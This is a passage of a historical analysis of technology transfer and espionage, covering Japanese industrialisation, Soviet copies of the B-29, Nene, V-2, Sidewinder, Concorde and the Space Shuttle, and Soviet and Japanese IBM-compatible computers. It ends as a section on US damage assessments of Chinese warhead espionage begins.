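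The Japanese government also hired about 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who supplied 9,506 person-years of work, or about four years each. It sent students abroad and founded an engineering college under a Scottish head, where teaching was in English. The test cannot separate the effect of this training from that of the books. Most of the hiring came before the export boom, but the instructors could still help explain it, because their students would have reached industry in the 1880s, just as the books were multiplying. Industries close to British patents also stood to gain from trained engineers as well as from manuals.

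The books themselves partly depended on experts. Japanese libraries list only 608 translated technical books by 1900, so unless the catalogues miss most translations, the great majority of technical books in Japanese were original works. Writing them required people in Japan who understood the subject. The growing number of books may therefore be partly a result of technical progress as well as a cause.

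Japan's first modern cotton mill, at Kagoshima, is an example of technology spreading through both books and people. The local lord planned the mill after encountering an English book on cotton spinning, which his adviser had translated into Dutch so that he could read it himself. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired the adviser. The translation took only one of those years, though Juhász and colleagues attribute the delay to the language barrier. British engineers came to install the mill's British machines and train the workers.

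Japan's cotton spinning industry did badly for about a decade before it took off. In *Knowledge Diffusion and Industry Growth*, Braguinsky traced each company's knowledge to individual engineers and found that success required both competition and the right people to carry that knowledge. A later study of his, cited by Juhász and colleagues, found that mills with at least one college-educated engineer had higher productivity and returns in the 1890s. Large mills also taught their workers from translated catalogues and instructions by Platt Brothers, a British machine maker. An engineer who understood the process could train far more people with such texts than without them. The texts therefore probably reduced the number of experts who had to travel, but the Japanese case does not show that they could have replaced experts altogether.

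Technical books also weren't enough to produce industrial growth without a working economy. China had about 1,000 technical books in Chinese in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, many of them from a Soviet-inspired translation drive, but income per person was barely higher in 1961 than in 1950. Juhász and colleagues blame Mao's policies and describe codified knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for industrial growth.

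### Delay or a higher price?

Britain's bans failed to keep its technology at home, but rivals might have obtained it sooner without them. The best evidence of a delay comes from American cotton spinning. Brown seems to have been held back mainly by a lack of working knowledge, and British officials had seized models on their way to America only a few years before. The bans may therefore have delayed American spinning by a few years. They cannot explain most of the 21 years between Arkwright's patent of 1769 and Slater's first yarn, since the United States also fought a war of independence in that time and had little capital for factories.

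For machines that smugglers could insure, the export ban worked more like a tax. If insuring a machine against seizure cost a tenth of its value, a foreign mill paid roughly 10 percent more and still got the machine. Recruiters also had to offer artisans enough to make up for the legal risk. Higher prices could still cause delay by making some foreign mills unprofitable, but a government willing to pay, as France's was, could largely avoid the delay.

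The machinery ban may have helped rivals become independent of Britain. According to *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* from Grace's Guide, many British industrialists opposed the controls partly because they would encourage other countries to develop their own industries. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, began building textile machines in what is now Belgium in 1799, and his family's company became a major supplier to continental Europe. Because foreign mills could not legally buy machines from Britain, they had more reason to buy from him.

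## Soviet aircraft, missiles and spacecraft compared with their Western models

Anyone can compare a Soviet aircraft part by part with the Western one it resembled, without relying on ministries' claims or spies' memories. The parts show what the engineers copied and what they redesigned. The dates show whether the Western design could have reached them in time to matter, and the performance gives some idea of what they lost by copying. It is much harder to tell from the finished machine how they got the design, and several famous Soviet copies involved little or no espionage.

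| Soviet product | What the Soviets worked from | How they got it | Western date | Soviet date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-4 bomber | Three flyable B-29s | Kept them after emergency landings | First flight, September 1942 | First flight, May 1947 |
| RD-45 jet engine | Rolls-Royce Nene engines | Bought them openly | First run, October 1944 | In service in the MiG-15 by 1949 |
| R-1 rocket | V-2 parts, factories and engineers | Seized them in occupied Germany | First successful launch, October 1942 | First successful launch, October 1948 |
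| K-13 missile | An unexploded Sidewinder | Received it from China | In service, 1956 | In service, about 1960 |
| Tu-144 airliner | Some Concorde documents | Espionage and open publications | First flight, March 1969 | First flight, December 1968 |
| Buran shuttle | Many American documents | Mostly open publications, some theft | First orbital flight, April 1981 | First orbital flight, November 1988 |

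### The Tu-4

By the spring of 1945 the Soviet Union had only about 32 serviceable four-engine bombers, all of an outdated, unreliable type, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*. The United States had refused to supply the B-29, its most advanced bomber. But in 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings at Vladivostok during the war against Japan. The Soviet Union was still neutral in that war, so it interned the crews, and it kept the aircraft. A fourth B-29 crashed nearby and provided spare parts.

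Andrei Tupolev, the designer Stalin told to copy the B-29, would have preferred to build his own bomber. His bureau had been working on a long-range bomber called Samolet 64 since January 1945, and he thought it could beat the B-29 in range and payload. But it was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). In June 1945 Stalin cancelled it and demanded an exact copy of the B-29 within two years. He thought that changing one part would force changes in others and delay the project. As a result, suppliers sometimes had to copy an American component when they already made a better one.

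Tupolev's engineers took apart one B-29, kept a second on the ground as a reference and continued to fly the third. They measured, photographed and labelled about 105,000 parts and analysed what each was made of. A thousand draughtsmen turned the results into 40,000 drawings. About 900 factories and research institutes then had to learn to make the parts.

Soviet engineers had a complete B-29 to copy when they designed the Tu-4, but they still had to redo much of the structural analysis because they could not match its aluminium skin. The standard thickness was a sixteenth of an inch, or 1.5875 millimetres, which Soviet mills could not roll. Using 1.8-millimetre sheet everywhere would have made the skin about 13 percent heavier, while thinner sheet might have been too weak in places. The engineers therefore worked out how much strength each panel needed and chose thicknesses between 0.8 and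 1.8 millimetres. The finished Tu-4 weighed only about 1 percent more than the B-29.

Soviet engineers did not copy every part of the B-29. The Tu-4 had Soviet cannon in place of American machine guns, and it needed a Soviet system for identifying friendly aircraft. Its engines were also Soviet, although Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* notes that their cylinders resembled those of an American engine that Soviet factories had made under licence. No Soviet factory could make the large tyres, so agents bought them in the West as war surplus. Soviet engineers did copy the computerised system that aimed the B-29's guns by remote control, which Western observers had thought they could not do.

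Stories of mindless copying are partly true. The engineers reproduced a repair patch on the fuselage and the exact colours of the interior. Leonid Kerber, who worked on the aircraft, told the historian Von Hardesty that they did this to protect themselves from the secret police, who might have treated any visible difference as disobedience. Meanwhile, Tupolev was changing more important but less obvious parts. The patch therefore shows that the engineers were frightened, but it is not evidence of how well they understood the aircraft.

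The first Tu-4 flew on 19 May 1947, just under 23 months after Stalin's order. Boeing had taken about 25 months from the order for its first prototypes to the first flight of a B-29. The Soviets were further along by then, because their aircraft came off a production line, but having a working B-29 to copy had not made the job quick. The Tu-4 then suffered from overheating engines, runaway propellers and faulty landing gear, and it entered service in large numbers only in 1949.

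Some of these faults resembled the B-29's. CBS News' *Piece By Piece* reports that the Soviets copied some flaws along with the design, and quotes the director of the Tupolev museum as saying that Soviet engines caught fire just like the American ones. But the engines were not copies, and both countries were pushing large piston engines close to their limits, so the shared fault is weak evidence of a shared design.

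Air & Space Forces Magazine probably overstates the Tu-4's importance in arguing that the Soviet Union could not have delivered nuclear weapons for many years without it. The country first dropped an atomic bomb from an aircraft, a Tu-4, in October 1951, more than two years after its first nuclear test. A Soviet-designed bomber that entered service two years after the Tu-4 would have delayed that drop very little. Samolet 64 might have taken longer, since it would have needed much of the same new electronics and equipment, but nobody has a firm date for when it would have been ready.

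The Tu-4 may have benefited its suppliers more than the air force. Soviet factories had built simple aircraft well and in huge numbers but struggled to maintain quality on complicated ones. For the Tu-4 they had to master new alloys, plastics and electronics and deliver parts that fitted together. Tupolev had each ministry appoint a senior official who would answer to Beria for late or faulty parts, and Sergei Korolev later ran the Soviet space programme in the same way. The size of the gain is uncertain, because German equipment and specialists were also reaching Soviet industry in those years. But Tupolev's bureau was able to improve on the design it had copied, developing it into the Tu-85, which flew in 1951 and had nearly double the Tu-4's range.

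### An engine, a rocket and a missile

The Nene is a better example than the Tu-4 of a foreign product removing a bottleneck. In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell the Soviet Union some Nene jet engines. The Soviets were relying mainly on copies of German wartime engines with less than half the Nene's thrust. They knew enough aerodynamics to design a fast fighter but had no engine powerful enough for it. The MiG-15 flew with a Nene in December 1947, and Soviet factories were soon making their own version without a licence. Vladimir Klimov's bureau then developed a more powerful engine from it.

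Copying a jet engine is hard because the turbine blades must survive great heat while spinning at high speed, and measuring a blade does not show how to make its alloy. The Soviets did it within about two years, helped by having plenty of engines to take apart and test. They were also developing powerful engines of their own, so they would eventually have had a good jet fighter even without the copy, but it might well have come too late for the Korean War, in which the MiG-15 surprised American pilots in November 1950.

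Weiss listed the B-29 and Nene copies among the clues that led him to suspect a Soviet campaign of technology theft in the 1970s. Neither the bombers nor the engines came from a spy, so the copies were good evidence that Soviet engineers could reproduce Western designs, but not evidence of successful Soviet espionage.

The Soviets had German engineers as well as hardware to work with on the V-2, the long-range rocket that Germany fired at London and Antwerp. American troops had already removed parts for about a hundred rockets, and the leading designers had gone with the Americans. The Soviets gathered what remained, had German engineers restart some of the work in Germany, and took many of these engineers to the Soviet Union in October 1946. A year later, the Soviets were launching V-2s assembled from German parts.

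Making the rocket from Soviet parts took another year. The Soviet engineer Boris Chertok recalled in his memoirs that the V-2 contained 86 kinds of steel, of which Soviet industry could match only 32 in 1947. The copy, the R-1, flew successfully in October 1948 and entered service in 1950. By then it had limited military use, because it could carry a conventional warhead only about 270 kilometres. But the Soviets had gained factories, test ranges and trained crews. They kept the German specialists away from their most important later designs and sent them home during the 1950s, so by then they had mostly absorbed whatever they still needed from the Germans.

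The Sidewinder, an American missile that homes in on engine heat, was much easier to copy. In September 1958 Taiwanese fighters fired Sidewinders at Chinese MiGs. According to the usual account, one lodged in a MiG without exploding, the pilot landed, and China passed the missile to the Soviet Union. The Soviet copy, the K-13, was in service about two years later. Gennady Sokolovsky, an engineer at the bureau that made Soviet air-to-air missiles, later compared the Sidewinder to a university course in missile construction.

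Soviet engineers learned so much from the Sidewinder because it was simple. It had few moving parts and came apart into sections, so they could see how each problem had been solved and make something similar with the skills they had. In 1967 agents working for Moscow stole a whole Sidewinder from an air base in West Germany and sent it to Moscow as air freight. The theft was far more daring than receiving a missile from China, but it must have saved much less time, because the K-13, the Soviet copy, had already been in service for years.

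### The Tu-144

Western newspapers nicknamed the Tu-144, the Soviet supersonic airliner, "Concordski" because it looked so much like the Anglo-French Concorde. In 1965 French police arrested Sergei Pavlov, who ran the Paris office of the Soviet airline Aeroflot and had collected documents on Concorde.

The Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde, so its designers cannot have copied a finished aircraft as Tupolev copied the B-29. They may have used stolen drawings or published research. But an airliner that flies at twice the speed of sound needs a long thin body and a triangular wing, so designers would have arrived at a similar shape even without copying.

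The two aircraft also differed in the parts that were hardest to design. The first Tu-144 had its four engines side by side under the middle of the aircraft, while Concorde's were in two pairs. The early Soviet engines had to burn extra fuel in their exhausts throughout supersonic flight, but Concorde's did so only for take-off and acceleration. Tupolev's bureau redesigned the Tu-144 heavily after the prototype, moving the engines and adding small retractable wings near the nose. The Tu-144 carried passengers on only 55 flights, in 1977 and 1978, while Concorde stayed in service until 2003.

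If spies did help with the Tu-144, their help did not extend to its engines or economics. A comparison of first flights alone would make the Tu-144 look like a success, but flying before Concorde brought it very little benefit.

### What the Soviets took for Buran

The most disputed resemblance is between Buran, the Soviet space shuttle, and the American shuttle. The Soviet government approved the programme in a decree of 17 February 1976, which The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* describes. Buran had to carry 30 tons into orbit and bring 20 tons back, compared with the 29 and 14 tons that Soviet analysts gave for the American shuttle.

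Six Soviet institutes had concluded in 1974 that a space shuttle made little economic sense for their country. One of them also calculated that the American shuttle would not save money as NASA promised, and inferred that it must have a hidden military purpose. Soviet leaders ordered Buran largely to match this supposed threat. The most important thing they copied was therefore the decision to have a shuttle, which they could learn about from newspapers without spying.

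Buran's fuselage closely resembled the American shuttle's, but The Space Review's *Theft, the sincerest form of flattery* rejects the idea that Buran was a copy. Some of its features could not have come from drawings of the American shuttle, which carried its main engines in its tail. Buran's designers put them on the launch rocket, Energiya, which completely changed how the orbiter flew and let the rocket lift other heavy loads without it. Buran could also fly and land without a crew, as National Geographic describes, and did so on its only flight.

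American documents still helped. In its 1985 white paper on Soviet acquisitions, the Pentagon listed documents on the airframe, heat shielding, flight computers and propulsion, and claimed that they had saved the Soviets years of research. The Soviets set aside more than 50,000 roubles, roughly $140,000, for documents on the orbiter's control system alone.

Much of this material was public. *Potential for the Transfer of US Space Technology to the Soviet Union*, a then-secret 1984 estimate by the Director of Central Intelligence, judged that well over half of the aerospace material acquired by Soviet intelligence services was unclassified. According to Discover's *Real-Life Rogue One*, embassy staff at first bought copies of public documents from the US Government Printing Office, and the Soviets later collected thousands more documents by computer.

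The highest-valued item in the estimate is a set of NASA measurements of how hot the shuttle's surface became on its second and third flights. NASA thought they could save the Soviets the equivalent of $750 million in research. It released them in June 1982, more than six years after the decree, so they could help engineers check and refine a heat shield but could not have led the Soviets to choose a shuttle. Since anyone could read the measurements, none of that saving should be credited to espionage.

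Some writers say the Soviets got the shuttle's specifications through espionage, and others say they came from open sources. Both could be describing the same events, because Soviet officials treated every acquisition for the Military-Industrial Commission as an intelligence operation, no matter who collected it or how, according to the Director of Central Intelligence. A KGB officer who bought a NASA report was doing intelligence work by that standard, even though he stole nothing.

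Theft did contribute to Soviet space technology more generally. The intelligence services acquired classified, export-controlled and proprietary material. According to the declassified estimate, a clandestinely acquired item usually had a more direct effect on military programmes than an open one, but open material contributed more to the space effort as a whole because there was so much of it. The estimate does not divide the shuttle's savings between clandestine and open material, so any figure for the effect of theft on Buran would be a guess.

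### Was Buran a rejected NASA design?

Weiss wrote that "the Soviet Space Shuttle was a rejected NASA design". The sentence appears in his account of the operation to supply Line X with faulty technology, so he seems to mean that American officials planted the design. Discover repeats the story.

The dates rule this out for the vehicle as a whole. Weiss proposed the operation to Casey in January 1982, almost six years after the decree. By 1980, the CIA had worked out from satellite photographs and other evidence that the Soviet Union was building a shuttle.

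A weaker version of Weiss's claim could still be true. American officials may have passed on bad data about some component after 1982, or Soviet engineers may have independently chosen a design that NASA had rejected. NASA studied so many designs in the early 1970s that almost any shuttle would have resembled one of them. But Weiss named no component or rejected design, and Buran returned safely from orbit, so no planted fault was serious enough to destroy it.

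Brezhnev approved Buran, the Soviet space shuttle, on 17 February 1976. Several veterans of the programme remembered that he was persuaded by a study by two mathematicians, who thought the American shuttle could dive over Moscow and drop a nuclear bomb. The first version of that study went to the printers on 26 February, so it may have strengthened his commitment but cannot have caused the decision.

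American intelligence dated the Soviet decision to copy the shuttle to 1973–74, based on a surge in translations of NASA documents and on construction at factories. The decree suggests that this date was about two years too early, or that analysts had mistaken serious interest for a decision. In June 1974 the six institutes were still advising that a shuttle did not make economic sense. According to The Space Review's *The sounds of distant thunder*, the CIA sometimes drew wrong conclusions from the evidence it collected on the programme.

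### Late copies and misleading resemblances

A copy lags behind the original by the age of the example when the recipient gets it plus the time the recipient then takes to copy it. The first B-29 landed at Vladivostok less than two months after the type entered combat, so almost all of the Tu-4's five-year lag came from the delay before Stalin's order to copy it and the time spent copying. The Sidewinder was two years old when the Soviets got one, and copying it took about two more years.

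Such a lag matters more when the field is moving fast. A four-year lag made little difference for a short-range missile that both sides kept improving for decades, but five years was too long for a propeller bomber, because the first American B-47 jet bomber flew only seven months after the first Tu-4. In Korea, Soviet-built MiG-15s with engines derived from the Nene shot down B-29s, the bomber that the Soviets had copied to make the Tu-4. The Soviets had 847 Tu-4s by 1952 and began replacing them with jets in 1954.

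The 1984 estimate put the usual Soviet delay between acquiring a technology and fielding it in a weapon at five to ten years, although some recent cases had taken only two or three. It said that using Western technology could be faster because Soviet designers trusted it enough to skip much of the testing they would have given their own. A proven example could therefore save time even when they already knew how to build the technology themselves, though they would also inherit any mistakes the tests might have caught.

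Intelligence agencies also relied on resemblance as evidence of copying. The Director of Central Intelligence was confident that the Soviets had copied or benefited greatly from American designs in their satellite navigation system, a relay satellite system and the computer of a planned spaceplane, partly because the Soviet and American designs were so similar. Similarity is reasonable evidence for a computer, because thousands of circuits can be arranged in many ways and two teams would be unlikely to choose the same arrangement by chance. It is much weaker evidence for the outline of an aircraft, which physics and the mission largely determine.

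A Soviet design that doesn't resemble a Western one may also have drawn on stolen information. Knowing another programme's test results, failed approaches and choice of materials can save years of work without leaving a recognisable trace in the finished design. If the Soviets had used NASA's heating data to make Buran's heat shield lighter, the shield might have looked less like the American one than it would have without the data.

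## Soviet and Japanese copies of IBM computers compared

From the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies developed a family of computers modelled on IBM's, and in the 1970s Fujitsu and Hitachi began making large computers that ran IBM software. A computer meant to run another company's programs has to behave exactly as the original does. By 1990 the Japanese companies were competing with IBM's best machines, while the Soviet copies had probably fallen further behind. Both efforts involved covert attempts to obtain IBM's secrets, so espionage alone cannot explain the difference.

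### Why the Soviet Union chose IBM's design

*Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) describes how Soviet engineers completed the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe in 1951. But they designed their machines mainly for scientific calculation, and the country had no equivalent of the American companies that already sold cash registers and punched-card machines to offices. IBM built more than 14,000 computers of a single series between 1960 and 1963, while the Soviet Union made perhaps 3,000 of its M-20 and M-220 computers in about 15 years.

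Soviet users had to write much of their own software, and because they modified their machines, a program written for one computer often would not run on another of the same model. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. The design had already succeeded, and a compatible Soviet family could use IBM's large library of software. Soviet buyers could also fill gaps with imported IBM equipment. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), some people in the Soviet Union strongly opposed copying IBM because they found it degrading.

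The decision officially dates from December 1969, when the Soviet Union and five East European countries agreed to build the Unified System, usually called Ryad, but it was probably made more gradually. Holland (1974) reported in *Soviet Cybernetics Review* that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the plan about ten years earlier.

The Soviets secretly acquired some System/360 computers in the mid-to-late 1960s, and *Time* reported that the KGB had apparently taken one from West Germany. But IBM had legally exported machines to the Soviet bloc, and much of the software was public. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concluded that IBM's technical information, both open and proprietary, had helped the Soviets more than studying the hardware had. The CIA did not estimate how much of this help came from espionage.

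### What the copying involved

Davis and Goodman described Ryad as "effectively a reverse engineering" of the System/360 in *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978). Ryad's engineers mostly copied how the System/360 responded to each instruction and used their own circuits to produce the same response.

Most System/360 models carried out each instruction as a stored sequence of much smaller steps, called microcode. IBM had written this microcode for its own components, and it was practically useless to the Soviet engineers because their circuits ran at different speeds. They may have tried to use it anyway in the ES-1020, a small Ryad model, which would help explain why the first ES-1020s failed. They eventually wrote their own microcode.

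The operating systems, the programs that manage a computer's resources, were much closer copies. Their commands and messages were still in English, so some Soviet operators had to work with dictionaries. Yet Western experts judged that the copyists took about as long to adapt this software as IBM had taken to write it. The copyists had to fix many small problems caused by differences in hardware, tedious work that young programmers disliked. They also lacked experience in testing large programs and, according to the CIA, did not really understand why IBM had structured its systems as it had. Copying may still have saved time, because Soviet programmers might have needed longer to write a comparable system from scratch.

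Components caused similar trouble. The circuit diagrams for an important Soviet chip series were at first identical to those of Texas Instruments. Soviet engineers later added a transistor to each circuit, probably because they could not match an American manufacturing process that kept the chips fast.

The ES-1050, a large Ryad model, used 12-layer circuit boards, although American designers rarely used more than four layers for similar work. Western publications had praised multilayer boards, and the Soviet designers may not have noticed that American engineers had lost enthusiasm for them because so many came out faulty. Some ES-1050s barely worked for long periods after installation.

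East German engineers copied IBM more closely. They took its equipment apart, measured it and analysed its circuits. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), they needed at least 7,000 man-years of scientific and engineering work to reach production prototypes. Their ES-1040 was reliable and could run an unmodified IBM operating system.

### Late, scarce and underpowered

Soviet officials hinted that 12,000 to 15,000 Ryads would be available by 1975. The whole bloc built about 1,700. These machines were also slower than planned and usually had only a quarter of the planned memory:

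| Model | Closest IBM model | Speed planned (thousand operations per second) | Speed achieved | Memory planned (thousand characters) | Memory usually installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1020 | 360/30 | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
| ES-1030 | 360/40 | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
| ES-1040 | 360/50 | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

Users of the smaller Soviet models complained of overheating and frequent breakdowns, especially in the disk drives, which let in dust. An ES-1030 cost about 900,000 roubles, or $1.24 million at the official exchange rate, while its IBM counterpart cost about $250,000.

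IBM delivered its first System/360 computers in 1965, and serial production of the Soviet copy began a little over seven years later, in late 1972. The next generation took longer to copy. IBM's System/370 appeared in 1970–71, and in late 1979 the Soviets were shipping their version without one of the original's most important features. In 1980 the CIA predicted that Soviet users in the late 1980s would have computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. That implies a lag of around 15 years, the same figure Gorbachev's former science adviser later gave.

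A Fortune article on CNN Money (1985) reported that the leading Soviet computers were copies of mainframes that IBM had stopped making six to ten years earlier. The lag was longer if measured from when IBM started making them.

### The domestic designs

Ryad took over factories that had been building other computers. The Minsk plant switched from the Minsk-32, the most widely used Soviet computer for data processing, and the Kazan plant from the M-222. Soviet pressure to join the programme also hurt Poland's chances of selling its successful ODRA computers, which it built under a British licence.

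The Soviet Union may not have given up anything better by copying IBM. Its Minsk-32 was obsolete and failed every 20 hours on average. Soviet engineers also continued to develop their own high-speed scientific computers, such as the Elbrus, but these fell behind American machines too. An American company first delivered a supercomputer to a customer in 1976, and the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) forecast that the Soviet Union would not have one before 1985.

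Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers who belonged to Julius Rosenberg's spy ring, had promoted an alternative to large mainframes. Usdin, in *Tracking Julius Rosenberg's Lesser Known Associates* (2005), cites their Soviet case officer's claim that they handed over more than 9,000 pages on over 100 weapons programmes during the Second World War. They helped design manufacturing processes at Western Electric, so they had to understand how complete radars and gun-aiming computers worked. In 1949 Soviet factories began mass-producing replicas of an American radar whose plans Barr had supplied.

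Barr and Sarant fled to the Soviet bloc in 1950 as the FBI closed in on their spy ring. In Czechoslovakia they led a team that built a computer for aiming anti-aircraft guns, based on designs they had worked with in the United States. They moved to Leningrad in 1956, and by 1959 their laboratory had a prototype computer that fit on a kitchen table. Sarant argued for small, mass-produced computers when the Soviet computer establishment favoured machines that filled a room.

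In 1962 Sarant persuaded Nikita Khrushchev to create a huge microelectronics centre at Zelenograd, a new city near Moscow, and became its second-in-command. He lost the post soon after Khrushchev fell from power in 1964. He and Barr went back to their Leningrad bureau, where they developed a computer that American reviewers called "the first Soviet production computer that can be fairly characterized as well engineered". Their last major success was a fire-control computer for submarines. In 1972 the government merged the bureau into a much larger organisation, and Sarant resigned the next year.

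It is hard to say how much Barr and Sarant sped up Soviet microelectronics as a whole, because Zelenograd was already under construction when Sarant made his pitch and much of their story comes from Barr's recollections. According to Physics Today (1985), both had been known as competent but not particularly outstanding engineers. Usdin blames Soviet politics for their decline and does not connect it with Ryad.

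### How Japan caught up

Fujitsu released Japan's first commercial computer in 1954, but in the late 1950s the country still relied on IBM and other foreign suppliers. *Computers, Inc* (Anchordoguy, 1989) describes how the government then protected domestic makers, gave them financial aid and organised joint research.

The government also set up a partly public rental company, the Japan Electronic Computer Company. Customers usually rented computers, so makers paid to build a machine up front and earned the money back over several years. IBM could afford to wait, but its small Japanese rivals could not. The rental company took over this financing, although the makers still had to produce computers that customers wanted. NTT, the public telephone company, was also a loyal customer of Fujitsu and sponsored its research.

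Japanese companies had legal access to American designs as well. The Japanese government required IBM to license its patents to them before it could manufacture in Japan. Hitachi licensed technology from RCA, an American company whose computers largely followed the System/360.

Fujitsu's most valuable partner was probably Gene Amdahl, one of the System/360's chief designers, who had left IBM to start his own company. When he ran short of money, Fujitsu bought about 30 percent of the company and manufactured its first computer, the 470 V/6. An American insurer paid $5.5 million for one, $1.3 million less than IBM charged for its equivalent, according to Time's *Computers*. Amdahl insisted the technology was his company's own, but Fujitsu gained experience building a machine that could compete with IBM's best.

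In 1990 Fujitsu announced a mainframe that it said could carry out 600 million instructions per second, compared with an estimated 210 million for IBM's newest (Time's *Computers Main Event Japan vs IBM*). The ratio is only a rough guide because the first figure came from Fujitsu itself. Sales are better evidence, and by the early 1990s Fujitsu was the world's second-largest computer maker, according to Tech Monitor.

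### The FBI sting of 1982

In the autumn of 1981 the FBI set up a fake Silicon Valley consulting firm called Glenmar Associates. Time's *Now, from the FBI* reported that representatives of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric had approached the firm by January, looking for information on IBM's newest computers. IBM supplied confidential documents as bait.

Kenji Hayashi, a senior Hitachi engineer, was particularly interested in the architecture of IBM's latest large computer, the 3081. He haggled before agreeing to pay $525,000, according to The Spectator (1982). Hitachi eventually paid a total of $622,000. Glenmar also sold confidential IBM tapes for about $26,000. Customs agents found the tapes in the luggage of Tomizoh Kimura, a Mitsubishi Electric employee, as he was about to fly to Tokyo.

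The FBI made its first arrests on 22 June 1982, and prosecutors had charged 18 people by late July. They dropped the case against Kimura for lack of evidence (The Christian Science Monitor's *Case dropped against one in Japanese-IBM case*, 1982). Hitachi at first planned to argue that the FBI had entrapped it, but in February 1983 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport stolen IBM secrets to Japan. The court fined Hitachi and Hayashi $10,000 each, less than 2 percent of what the company had paid for the documents (Time's *Hitachi pleads guilty*). Hitachi linked its plea to talks with IBM about a civil suit, which the two companies settled later that year. Mitsubishi Electric was still pleading not guilty when Hitachi changed its plea.

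A separate dispute over software cost Fujitsu far more. In 1982 IBM accused it of illegally copying operating systems. A private settlement in 1983 broke down, and the companies went to arbitration. Fujitsu paid IBM $833 million, plus an annual fee until 1997, according to Time's *Intellectual Property*. In return, Fujitsu could use the software and got limited access to IBM's new work. The sum reflects how much compatibility was worth to Fujitsu, but it doesn't measure how much time IBM's software had saved the company.

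Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric were acting for themselves, so the case was industrial espionage rather than state espionage. It also came too late to explain Japan's progress, because Hitachi was already one of IBM's main competitors. Earlier thefts may have gone undiscovered.

### Explaining the different outcomes

The Soviet Union was ahead of Japan in the early 1950s, so its starting position does not explain its failure. But Japan had overtaken it by the time Ryad production began. In 1972 Japan built about 3,000 digital computers, while the Soviet Union, with more than twice the population, built about 1,300.

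Poor components held the Soviets back more directly. Building 3,000 of the simplest Ryads a year would have taken 50–60 million integrated circuits, but the country produced only 30–40 million in 1972. Military buyers got first choice of the best circuits.

In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for making a type of computer memory. The factory had the capacity to produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5 percent of its capacity. The CIA report attributed the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment. Knowing exactly how to build the factory would not have solved that problem.

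Weak demand partly caused the component shortage. American chip makers said large production runs had taught them which steps caused the most faults. In 1983 companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as many as Soviet factories made. Soviet computer plants worked to production quotas and gave poor support to customers, who had few alternatives, whereas Japanese customers could choose between several domestic makers and IBM.

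East Germany also had a centrally planned economy and took part in the same programme, yet its ES-1040 was a good copy. This suggests that central planning did not prevent engineers from making one. However, the East Germans had close contacts with West German companies and used some Western components, and by 1975 they were building only about 100 ES-1040s a year.

That suggests access to foreign partners also mattered. The Soviets had some legal access, but CoCom, the Western export-control committee, limited what they could buy, and travel restrictions kept most of their engineers from working with foreign colleagues. They also failed to get a general licence for IBM's newer operating software. But access was not enough by itself. West European companies could work freely with American ones, yet Goodman noted in 1979 that most industrialised countries still had trouble competing with American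 computer makers even in their own markets.

Japan had better components, more demanding customers, more competition and closer partners than the Soviet Union. These advantages came together and reinforced each other, so these two cases cannot show how much each advantage mattered. They also cannot show whether the Soviet Union would have done better by developing its own designs.

### The cost of following IBM

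Compatibility also meant that IBM decided what its imitators had to build next. Virtual memory, the feature missing from the System/370 copies shipped in 1979, lets programs use disk storage as if it were main memory. Soviet or East German engineers could have added their own version to earlier Ryads, but those machines could not then have run IBM's operating systems, so the engineers chose to wait and follow IBM's design.

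IBM was also moving parts of its operating system into microcode that it kept secret. The CIA expected the Soviet bloc to respond by spying on IBM itself, since the bloc's computers would otherwise lose compatibility with IBM's.

The Japanese companies had the same problem, but they were close enough behind IBM that a few months mattered. A maker of compatible computers lost sales whenever IBM released a model it could not yet match, which helps explain why Hitachi paid so much for early information on the 3081. Fujitsu got some of the same advantage legally by paying IBM.

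Catching up with IBM did not protect Fujitsu when customers began to replace mainframes with smaller computers. After IBM reported its first annual loss, Fujitsu's chairman, Takuma Yamamoto, said his company probably couldn't avoid some of the same pain, and Fujitsu prepared to cut its profit forecasts.

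## US damage assessments of Chinese warhead espionage

When a government learns that a rival has stolen its secrets, it often writes a damage assessment, an official estimate of what the rival can now do. In 1999 American officials produced competing estimates of what China had gained from American nuclear warhead secrets. A House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, judged that the thefts had saved China years of work. The intelligence agencies said only that espionage had probably accelerated the Chinese programme. Neither group estimated when China would have had modern warheads without the espionage.

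### Why China wanted smaller warheads

China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb a little over two years later. Garwin, who drew up the design of the first American hydrogen device, calls this remarkable progress in *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads*. But Chinese warheads stayed heavy. The DF-5, the silo-based missile that could reach the United States, carried a single 4-to-5-megaton warhead.

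An enemy can aim at a silo because the silo doesn't move. Missiles on trucks or submarines are harder to find, but they can't lift as much. *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford critique of the committee's work (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), reproduces estimates that the DF-5 could carry 3,200 kilograms and the DF-31, a road-mobile missile then in development, only 700.

The area a nuclear blast devastates grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so a warhead with a lower yield loses proportionally less area than yield. The W88, which the US Navy carries on Trident submarines, yields about 500 kilotons, one ninth as much as a 4.5-megaton warhead. It would devastate about 23 percent as much ground (1 / 9^(2/3) = 0.23), yet it fits inside a cone less than six feet tall and 22 inches wide at the base.

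China held its last series of nuclear tests between 1992 and 1996, then signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The tests, apparently of small, light warheads, made some American analysts suspect that Chinese designers had seen American secrets.

### The walk-in document

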